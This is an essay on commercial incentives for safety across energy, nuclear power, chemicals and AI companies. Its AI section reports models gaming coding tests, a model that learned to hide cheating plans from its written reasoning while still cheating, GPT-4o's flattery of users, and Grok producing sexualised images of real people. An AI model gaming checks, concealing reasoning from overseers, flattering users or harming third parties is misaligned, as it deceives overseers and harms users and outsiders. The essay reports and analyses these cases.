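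Oil companies have typically sought returns of 15% or more on new oil and gas projects, while wind and solar farms often return 5–8%. Christophers thinks this gap matters more than any comparison of costs. The *IPS Journal* commentary concludes that governments should take direct responsibility for producing clean power, instead of paying private firms enough to keep them interested.

Much of this seems right, but it doesn't follow that private investment will dry up. A return of 7% is poor for an oil company but good for a pension fund if the risk is low. Large electricity users can also offer fixed prices privately, and Lempriere reports a growing British market for such contracts. In the example, a battery owner could buy electricity at £20 and sell it at £70, which would raise the midday price and lower the evening one. Batteries have become cheap enough for companies to do this on a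 large scale.

Recent investment figures are mixed. The International Energy Agency estimated in June 2025 that the world would invest about $2.2 trillion that year in clean energy, including grids and efficiency, and $1.1 trillion in fossil fuels. BloombergNEF, which counts differently and includes electric cars, put spending on the energy transition at a record $2.3 trillion for 2025, up 8% from the year before. But investment in renewable power fell by almost a tenth, mainly because of China.

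China has the cheapest solar panels in the world, so it is a good place to test whether low cost alone is enough to keep developers building. Until the end of May 2025, new solar farms there could still sell power at prices set by the government. From 1 June they had to sell it on the market, with weaker guarantees. Developers installed about 93 GW in May and about 14 GW in June.

Pakistan is a better case for the optimists. It imported about 17 GW of panels in 2024, largely because grid electricity had become expensive. A family with rooftop panels avoids paying the retail price, so low wholesale prices at midday hardly affect it. Even there, the government had helped by exempting panels from sales tax and letting owners sell surplus power to the grid on generous terms. Cheap solar power can therefore spread with little policy support where it replaces expensive retail electricity, but large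 projects that sell to a wholesale market already full of wind or solar power still seem to need a guaranteed price.

### The reversals of 2023 to 2026

Several companies and banks gave up clean-energy plans in these years, although panels and batteries were still getting cheaper.

Offshore wind was an exception to the falling costs. On 31 October 2023 the Danish developer Ørsted cancelled two projects off New Jersey with a combined capacity of about 2.2 GW. In May 2025 it dropped the 2.4 GW Hornsea 4 project off the English coast, which already had a contract for difference. The contract still protected Ørsted from a fall in the market price of electricity, but not from the increased cost of equipment and borrowing.

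The oil companies, by contrast, changed course because oil and gas became much more profitable after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. BP had planned in 2020 to cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It reduced the target to 25% in February 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025, when it raised oil and gas spending to about $10 billion a year and cut planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year. Its shareholders had been impatient with its lower returns. Shell loosened its 2030 emissions target in March 2024, and Norway's Equinor roughly halved its planned spending on renewable and low-carbon projects in February 2025. No law had required the companies' original plans, so they were free to weaken or abandon them.

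Banks also voluntarily made promises through the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021, whose members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. The six largest US banks left between December 2024 and early January 2025, after Donald Trump's election but before he took office. HSBC and Barclays left that summer, and the alliance closed in October. Republican state officials had accused such alliances of breaking antitrust law, so membership had become a legal risk, and any goodwill the banks gained from it was worth less under the new government.

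In one of the few proper comparisons from this episode, Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut their lending to high-emission industries any faster than banks without them. This suggests that the commitments cost the banks little while they lasted, which would also explain why the banks gave them up so easily.

In July 2025 the US Congress passed a budget law that ended the $7,500 tax credit for buyers of electric cars on 30 September and set early deadlines for the tax credits on wind and solar farms. Americans hurried to claim the car credit, buying about 438,000 electric cars in the third quarter, then bought about 234,000 in the fourth. In December Ford announced $19.5 billion in charges, mostly from cancelling or cutting back electric models.

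Europe kept its limits on carmakers' emissions. Michigan Public's *Tesla profits slumped 46% last year, as it lost its crown* (2026) reports that in December 2025 buyers in the European Union registered more fully electric cars than petrol cars for the first time, and that European sales of electric cars that month were more than 50% higher than a year earlier. Carmakers on both continents could buy much the same batteries, so the cost of the technology can't explain why the two markets moved in opposite directions. Tariffs explain part of the difference, because they kept almost all cheap Chinese cars out of the United States.

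### How much of the change policy caused

American wind power comes closest to a repeated experiment, because Congress let the main tax credit for wind farms expire at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003 and restored it each time. New installations fell by 93% in 2000, 73% in 2002 and 77% in 2004, and recovered once the credit returned. Changes in the turbines themselves cannot explain swings this large, so the credit must have been responsible for most of them.

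But a swing of this kind overstates the effect of a policy on the total amount built. Suppose developers would build 10 GW every year regardless, and a deadline leads them to finish 3 GW early. They build 13 GW in the year before the deadline and 7 GW in the year after, a fall of 46%, but the policy has added nothing to the two-year total. The figures for Chinese solar farms and American electric cars have the same weakness. They show that companies and buyers respond quickly to financial incentives, but they are much weaker evidence of how many panels or cars there would have been without them.

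California's success with electric cars is even harder to interpret, because the state had rich buyers, cash rebates, federal tax credits and Tesla's first factory as well as its sales requirement. According to Legal Planet (2023), the state auditor concluded in 2021 that CARB had not done enough to measure how much each of its transport programmes had reduced emissions.

The best study of the requirement is in Pinter's *Essays in Industrial Organization and Environmental Policy* (2022), in chapters written with Sarah Armitage. Between 2009 and 2017, when California and nine other states had the requirement, carmakers introduced 18 electric models in the United States. Ten were petrol cars adapted to run on batteries. Developing one cost perhaps $100–400 million, compared with about $1 billion for an electric car designed from scratch. Carmakers sold few of these adapted cars, almost all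 in the ten states, so they probably made them because of the requirement. Most of the models designed from scratch were sold across the country, and the Nissan Leaf alone outsold all ten adapted models combined.

Pinter and Armitage modeled buyers' preferences and carmakers' profits to estimate what would have happened without the rule. They found that electric car sales would have been only modestly lower. Profits from the cars themselves were too small to explain why companies had introduced so many, so the companies must have expected later benefits worth at least three quarters of the development cost. That conclusion depends on the model and covers a period when electric cars were still rare.

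They also found that a new electric model benefited buyers by more than it hurt competing carmakers, and that the rule's credits let its maker capture up to half of that net benefit. The credits therefore gave companies more reason to introduce electric cars than the market alone did, but less than the cars' full value justified.

Pinter and Armitage then modelled replacing the rule with a subsidy for buyers in the same ten states. The subsidy was large enough to keep electric car sales there the same, and a tax on other cars paid for it. Carmakers charge the same price nationwide. Under the rule, they had to keep that price low to sell enough electric cars in the ten states, so buyers everywhere paid less. With the subsidy, they could charge more. Carmakers' profits rose by $570 million and consumers lost $1.4 billion.

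## When industries regulate themselves: nuclear power, chemicals and product testing

In clean energy, governments changed what was profitable by changing prices and rules. In other industries, companies have written and enforced their own safety rules, usually after an accident frightened the public and drew legislators' attention. Each company then wants its competitors to operate more safely, but it also has a reason to leave the expense to them. American nuclear power companies handled this problem much better than American chemical companies did.

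### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. That December the US electricity companies with nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects their plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because one company's accident could ruin the rest.

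The danger was partly political, because few voters distinguished careful reactor owners from careless ones, and a second accident might have closed every plant. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling, reported in 2011 that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the nuclear industry from expanding for over three decades.

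Owners are also financially liable for each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a large reactor must carry $500 million of insurance for harm to other people. If an accident costs more, every owner has to contribute up to $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a 5% surcharge. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at somebody else's plant. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the total available is about $16.3 billion, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If damages exceed that total, the companies owe nothing more and Congress decides what to do.

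Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, calls this arrangement "a suicide pact" and thinks it led the owners to create INPO. But it can't have been their main reason in 1979, because an owner could then owe only $5 million per reactor. Fear of closure or much harsher regulation was probably more important.

At the time of the oil spill commission's report, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third were INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks on site and watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO matches industry salaries, which government agencies often can't afford to do, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

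INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president shows all the grades to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, where anyone responsible for a 4 has to explain it. About 40% of sites had a 1 and nearly all the others a 2 or 3. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. INPO keeps the grades confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly, which means people living near a plant can't find out its grade.

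The grades also affect what owners pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the owners run jointly, covers damage to their plants and charges less for sites with good grades. An owner that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and none has tried. Federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, so losing NEIL's cover would be a serious problem.

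INPO has no legal authority over the companies, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors. The NRC does, and INPO makes sure the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules that a company fails to report. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and letters. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The case made INPO's reputation, although the plant shut down only after a government order, more than two years after INPO began reporting problems.

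### What happened to nuclear safety

US plants have become much more reliable since the 1980s. Emergency shutdowns are far less common, and by 2011 the industry had cut what the oil spill commission calls its collective radiation accident rate to a sixth of its 1980s level. In the chapter it wrote for the NRC report, INPO says the typical plant can now produce over 93% of its maximum output. It also admits that emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and that the industry is finding it hard to halve serious failures from their 2021 level.

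Most of these figures measure something owners wanted anyway. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that shuts down for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of sales, worth almost $1 million at $40 each. INPO may have helped companies find improvements that paid for themselves, as Porter would predict. That would be a real benefit, but we can learn less from it about precautions that only cost money.

The accidents that matter most happen too rarely for anyone to measure their risk directly. Suppose 100 reactors run for 45 years. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a meltdown every year, there is a 64% chance that none melts down. If the annual risk is twice as high, that chance is still 41%. A clean record is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is the lower of the two.

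Inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. INPO started a programme of inspections for such leaks the following year.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Investors also began to treat the companies as a group. *Postcards from the Edge* (Berchicci and King, 2007) describes research showing that after Bhopal an accident at one chemical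 company lowered the share prices of similar companies.

Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989 and required all its members to take part. A former president of the association called it "the industry's franchise to operate", as Lyon recounts in Regulation.

The programme included over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for doing badly. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of punishment was partly due to antitrust law, which restricts how competitors may punish each other. A joint standards body for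 AI companies would face the same difficulty.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used reports to the EPA from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, on releases of 246 toxic chemicals from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals for which the law requires companies to report smaller spills. The reporting threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

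Large plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below what they estimated was normal for its size and branch of the industry. Suppose a plant emits 1,300 units when 1,000 would be normal, and 1,250 a year later when 900 would be normal. It has cut its pollution but fallen further behind similar plants.

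Companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than those that did not, and polluted more for their size and type of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made them improve faster. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. This may be because a company with a poor record can join to look like its more careful competitors, and has less reason to make an effort once it has the programme's good name.

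Later estimates were no more favorable. In several of them, plants whose owners took part increased their toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9% relative to other plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 6% a year. All of this research relies on figures that companies estimate themselves and the EPA rarely checks. If members reported more honestly than other companies, the comparison would make them look worse than they were.

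Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, however, estimated in 2013 that the programme substantially reduced accidents at members' plants. If both findings are right, they fit the economics of externalities rather well, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the routine emissions.

The programme also seems to have been good for business. Berchicci and King report that it brought large financial gains to most companies in the industry, and that non-members gained more than members. After the programme began, one company's accident did less damage to other companies' share prices. So the industry largely achieved its private goal of repairing its shared reputation, but there was no sign that members were cutting pollution faster than non-members.

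In the mid-2000s the association began to require outside auditors to certify its members' management systems. The pollution studies used data from before that change, so they can't show whether the audits helped. The closest evidence comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that depends on outside certification. Berchicci and King cite several studies in which companies improved after obtaining the certificate. That is encouraging, although a company that has already decided to clean up may be more likely to apply for one.

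### Who pays the inspector

An outside auditor may not be independent, because the company being inspected usually chooses and pays the auditor. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those hired the usual way to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

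An insurer has another reason to inspect honestly, because it pays for accidents caused by faults it misses. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year. Boiler owners paid it a premium that covered both insurance and regular visits from its inspectors.

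An insurer has a financial interest in preventing only the losses it covers. Suppose a careful inspection costs $800 and lowers the yearly chance of an explosion from 2% to 1%. An explosion would do $50,000 of damage to the factory and $100,000 to its neighbours. If the policy covers only the factory, the inspection saves the insurer $500 a year, so the insurer won't pay for it. If the policy also covers the neighbours, the inspection saves $1,500 and the insurer will pay. Compulsory insurance for AI developers would likewise give insurers a financial interest in preventing only the losses it covered.

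William Merrill, who had inspected electrical wiring at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, opened Underwriters Laboratories (UL) the following year with money from fire insurers. UL tests electrical goods and many other products. The insurers bore the losses from fires, so they wanted strict tests. Manufacturers wanted UL's label because it made their products easier to sell and insure. Over time manufacturers' fees replaced the insurers' money, and UL's testing business has been a listed company since 2024. A careless test would now damage UL's reputation and perhaps lose it official recognition, but UL wouldn't have to pay for the fire as an insurer would. Manufacturers can also take their products to competing laboratories, which could tempt UL to be lenient. US workplace regulators limit this danger by deciding which laboratories are acceptable.

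Berchicci and King describe research by Franco Furger on how self-regulation weakened in shipping. Furger found that the industry's private safety bodies could enforce their standards as long as insurers rewarded compliance and several organisations monitored the same ships. These bodies lost their power when competition intensified and new firms entered the business.

No study of boiler insurance or UL is as careful as King and Lenox's study of chemicals. Boiler explosions became much rarer, but steel and boiler design also improved, and governments eventually wrote their own rules. Massachusetts did so in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people.

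| | INPO | Responsible Care, before outside certification | Insurer-backed testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Very strong, since one accident could close every plant | Strong after Bhopal | Weak, but the insurer shares the loss |
| Ability to measure | Good, with few sites and frequent inspections | Poor, since members assessed themselves | Good for a particular boiler or product |
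| Penalties | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, reports to the NRC | Mild pressure from other members | Higher premiums, no insurance or no label |
| Outside regulator | NRC, which works with INPO and can close a plant | EPA and others, with no formal role in the programme | Little at first, later safety codes |
| Result | Much better reliability, though INPO's share of the credit is unclear | No faster cuts in pollution, possibly fewer accidents | Probably fewer accidents, but no careful comparison |

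### How much the regulator mattered

The NRC may deserve the credit for INPO's success. Rees himself thought INPO could stop companies from shirking because it could draw on the threat of government penalties. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so plants might have improved without INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls independent regulation the public's best protection and has opposed replacing NRC engineering inspections with companies' self-assessments. The group has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

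Evidence from other industries supports this objection. Between 2004 and 2009 offshore oil and gas workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission blamed differences in safety culture and regulation. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008. In the same year a dam at a Tennessee power station collapsed and released over a billion gallons of coal ash, a waste that the electricity industry had promised to manage under a voluntary plan.

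But having a regulator can't be the whole explanation. The NRC was already regulating nuclear plants when Three Mile Island melted down, and the EPA regulated chemical plants throughout the period King and Lenox studied. The nuclear industry added a body that knew the plants well, could make a chief executive uncomfortable in front of other chief executives, and could refer serious cases to someone with the power to act. The chemical association lacked reliable information about its members and had no arrangement for referring cases to the EPA.

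A government programme for toxic chemicals, called 33/50, gives some support to this explanation. Companies promised to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by a third and then by half. Joining was voluntary, as it was for Responsible Care, but here the EPA monitored whether companies kept their promises. Berchicci and King cite a study which found that participants improved more than other companies did.

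Private inspection therefore seems to work best as an addition to public regulation. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Place gives most of the credit to the plants' own staff rather than to INPO.

### How far three cases can take us

A few cases are enough to disprove a general rule. The chemical industry had a shared reputation, a detailed code and government regulators, but its members still did not cut pollution faster than other companies, so those three things aren't sufficient. Boiler insurers had little shared reputation to protect, so a shared reputation probably isn't always necessary. But INPO had all the advantages in the table, so we can't tell from its history, or from DuPont's, which of them were necessary.

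These industries, like DuPont, are also famous, so they are a poor sample. Berchicci and King cite a few wider comparisons. One, of four trade-association programmes, found that those with penalties for members worked better. Another found that US ski resorts in a programme with weak enforcement had worse environmental records than resorts outside it, even five years after the programme began.

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, the oil spill commission recommended that oil companies create their own version of INPO. It expected difficulties, because drilling companies are more varied than nuclear ones and guard their technology more closely. It also insisted that the new body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, which had fought stricter government rules for years. One industry representative had told the commission that the institute's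 safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". In 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

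## AI companies: where safety earns money and where it costs money

The owners of nuclear plants wanted fewer shutdowns even without inspections, because a stopped reactor earns nothing. AI companies have a similar reason to fix the faults their customers notice. A bank that asks a model to summarise a contract will find out fairly soon if the summary is wrong, but not whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon. The bank probably wouldn't pay much more for a model that refused. Most of the evidence from AI companies' own conduct fits this division between faults that customers notice and dangers to other people.

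### Faults that customers notice

Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and the models companies want to buy, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Businesses have reason to value them. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 51% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had caused some harm there, and the most common complaint was inaccuracy.

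Sales figures are weaker evidence of demand for safety. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on AI models, up from 12% in 2023, while OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27%. Anthropic is known for safety, and businesses are the customers who should care most about it, but Menlo gave much of the credit to the coding ability of Anthropic's model, Claude. To measure demand for safety itself, a researcher would have to watch customers choose between two models that differed only in safety.

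The history of training methods is more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this method, and ChatGPT depended on it. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks such as summarising a document, the trained models made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

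Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in the same year that training large models to be helpful and harmless improved their scores on most standard tests. But the two aims conflicted to some extent, since a model can avoid harm by declining to answer.

Programmers quickly notice when a model cheats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that passed a program's tests without solving the problem. When Anthropic released its next models in May 2025, it advertised that they were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks that invited them. The company was selling better alignment, which means that a model does what its developers and users intend.

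A fix can also hide a problem without solving it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model stopped writing the plan down but kept cheating. A customer might well be satisfied with either kind of fix, at least for a while.

### What incidents cost

The direct cost of an ordinary error is often tiny. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. As in Tsoy's model, the business that used the chatbot had to pay.

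Investors can impose a much larger cost. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of its market value on one day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard making a mistake about a space telescope. Some of that fall reflected a wider fear that Microsoft was overtaking Google in AI. Investors may therefore have been punishing Google partly for being slow, which would give it little incentive to test for longer.

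Security failures now give AI companies a stronger financial reason to contain their models. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. A charity that funds better containment may therefore only be saving the companies money on work they would now do anyway.

### When customers like the fault

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the update made it extremely flattering. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI said it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

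The company explained the cause in a post on 2 May. Developers train a model with reward signals, which are scores that determine which answers training reinforces. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in the usual automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

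Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that November that OpenAI had tried several versions and that people using this version were more likely to return every day. If that is right, the increase in daily return that made the update look commercially attractive was also a result of its fault.

Other research suggests that this result wasn't a fluke. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Part of the harm fell on the other person in the conflict, who hadn't chosen the chatbot.

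OpenAI quickly reversed the update, so customer pressure and public ridicule had some effect. But the flattery was crude enough that people posted examples as jokes, and a milder version might have lasted much longer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

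In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to require "any lawful use" in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

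President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of the initial punishment.

The contract's whole value was little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The greater danger was losing other customers. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of defence-related revenue were at risk in 2026, and that the total loss could reach "multiple billions" (extracts in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). According to ArcaMax, the company's lawyer said that more than 100 business customers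 had expressed doubts and that a financial firm had paused talks on a $50 million contract. The design company Figma, which had built features on Claude, warned its investors that it might lose government sales (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others*, 2026).

Anthropic made these estimates while asking judges for help, so it had a reason to stress the damage. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, a judge also blocked much of the government's campaign on 27 March, so nobody knows what the full punishment would have cost.

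But ordinary users rewarded the company. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, and Anthropic said that more than a million people signed up each day of the following week. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that the number of people deleting ChatGPT nearly quadrupled in a day. Some of Claude's rise had other causes. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* notes that it had already climbed from 42nd place into the top ten after a Super Bowl advertisement.

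Most new users of a chatbot pay nothing, so even a rush of this size may bring in little revenue. If seven million people joined in the week and 5% of them bought a $20 monthly subscription, they would bring in $84 million a year, less than the defence revenue that Rao thought was at risk. Anthropic may also have attracted recruits and won business from companies that trusted it more, but nobody has published an estimate of those gains.

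The courts have split. On 27 August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not use the dispute to cut Anthropic off from other agencies or from contractors' unrelated business (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider.

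The episode is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than any safety budget, because the company knowingly gave up income and risked much more; Hegseth had threatened the designation in advance. But the dispute concerned two uses of AI that many people already opposed and could easily understand. Extra testing, such as another month spent looking for a rare fault, would persuade hardly anyone to download an app. The Pentagon also found another supplier the same day, so Anthropic's refusal by itself did little to limit what the military could do with AI.

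### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers only days to check its new models for serious risks. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said they had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That may be true of many tests, but faster testing doesn't help much with dangers nobody has thought to test for.

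Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report on it until some weeks later. In 2023 the company had promised the US government that it would publish such reports for important new models. Google called the early version experimental, but millions of people could already use it.

Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in 2022 but held it back, saying it didn't want to speed up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won a lead among consumers that lasted for years. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when it thought a release would do less to push its rivals forward. The delay was a commercial sacrifice, and it may have taught the industry that caution costs money.

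*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and points out that OpenAI and Anthropic need ever better models to justify their valuations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, told Mills that people inside the companies keep asking themselves whether they should stop.

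### Harm to people who never chose the product

Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, asked it to undress women in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The users got what they asked for, so they had no reason to leave. Early on, xAI restricted the feature on the social network X to paying subscribers. It set tighter limits after several governments opened investigations and two blocked the chatbot.

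The cost of protecting outsiders can be measured more precisely for safeguards against biological weapons. In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic described filters that check a model's inputs and outputs and block requests for help with such weapons. The filters raised the computing cost of running the model by about 24% and made it refuse harmless requests slightly more often. This makes the product worse for biologists with innocent questions without visibly improving it for any customer. Anthropic nevertheless used filters of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 that May. A year after describing the first filters, it reported a version that added only about 1% to computing costs.

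This resembles, on a very small scale, the fall in the cost of solar panels. A safeguard that costs 1% is much easier to keep under pressure than one that costs 24%, and easier for a competitor or a regulator to demand. Anthropic paid for the expensive stage itself, and customer demand doesn't explain that decision well.

| Failure | Who notices | Likely effect on the company's income |
|---|---|---|
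| Wrong answers or broken code | The customer, usually soon | Customers leave |
| Flattery | Often nobody, since users like it | Use may increase |
| Sexualised images of strangers | The victims | Little until governments or the public react |
| Help with a biological weapon | Nobody until an attack | None in an ordinary year, then possibly ruin |

### How the companies' promises changed

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the policy's central idea as matching safeguards to risks, so that more capable models need stronger protection. In that version, Anthropic also promised to pause training if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. The promise was valuable because keeping it could cost the company a great deal of money.

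Anthropic has weakened or qualified it several times. In October 2024 the company extended the maximum time between rounds of testing from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. It also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead with a dangerous model without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes much the same argument, with the same weakness. In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model that needed its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by some of the most capable insiders.

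The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on its own. Its new policy separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Longitudinal review*, an anonymous and hostile critique of the company, says that hard commitments became "public goals". Anthropic said that the science of testing had not produced the clear thresholds it had hoped for, that governments had moved more slowly than it expected, and that one company could not meet the highest security standards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

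Kaplan's argument is stronger than critics sometimes allow, because the world may be no safer if one careful company stops and four careless ones continue. The new policy also required regular public reports on risk, which the old one had not. But the pause was supposed to bind Anthropic exactly when stopping would be expensive, and competitors were already moving ahead quickly in 2023. An outsider can't easily tell whether the company learned that the promise was unwise or only that it was becoming costly to keep.

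OpenAI added a similar provision to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind likewise states in its policy that its approach may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protections.

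Provisions like these could let one careless company lower standards at several others. They could also discourage carelessness, since a company that wants its rivals to stay careful has less reason to weaken its own safeguards if it expects them to do the same. This deterrent requires companies to see each other's safeguards clearly, and it would not stop a developer determined to win.

Companies have also failed to keep promises they never formally changed. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

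In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues measured more systematically how well 16 companies had complied with their voluntary commitments to the White House. They broke the commitments down into specific actions and checked public evidence for each one. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model files from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of these companies may have had good security that they didn't describe in public. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if companies put most effort into what outsiders notice.

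### What the ratings measure

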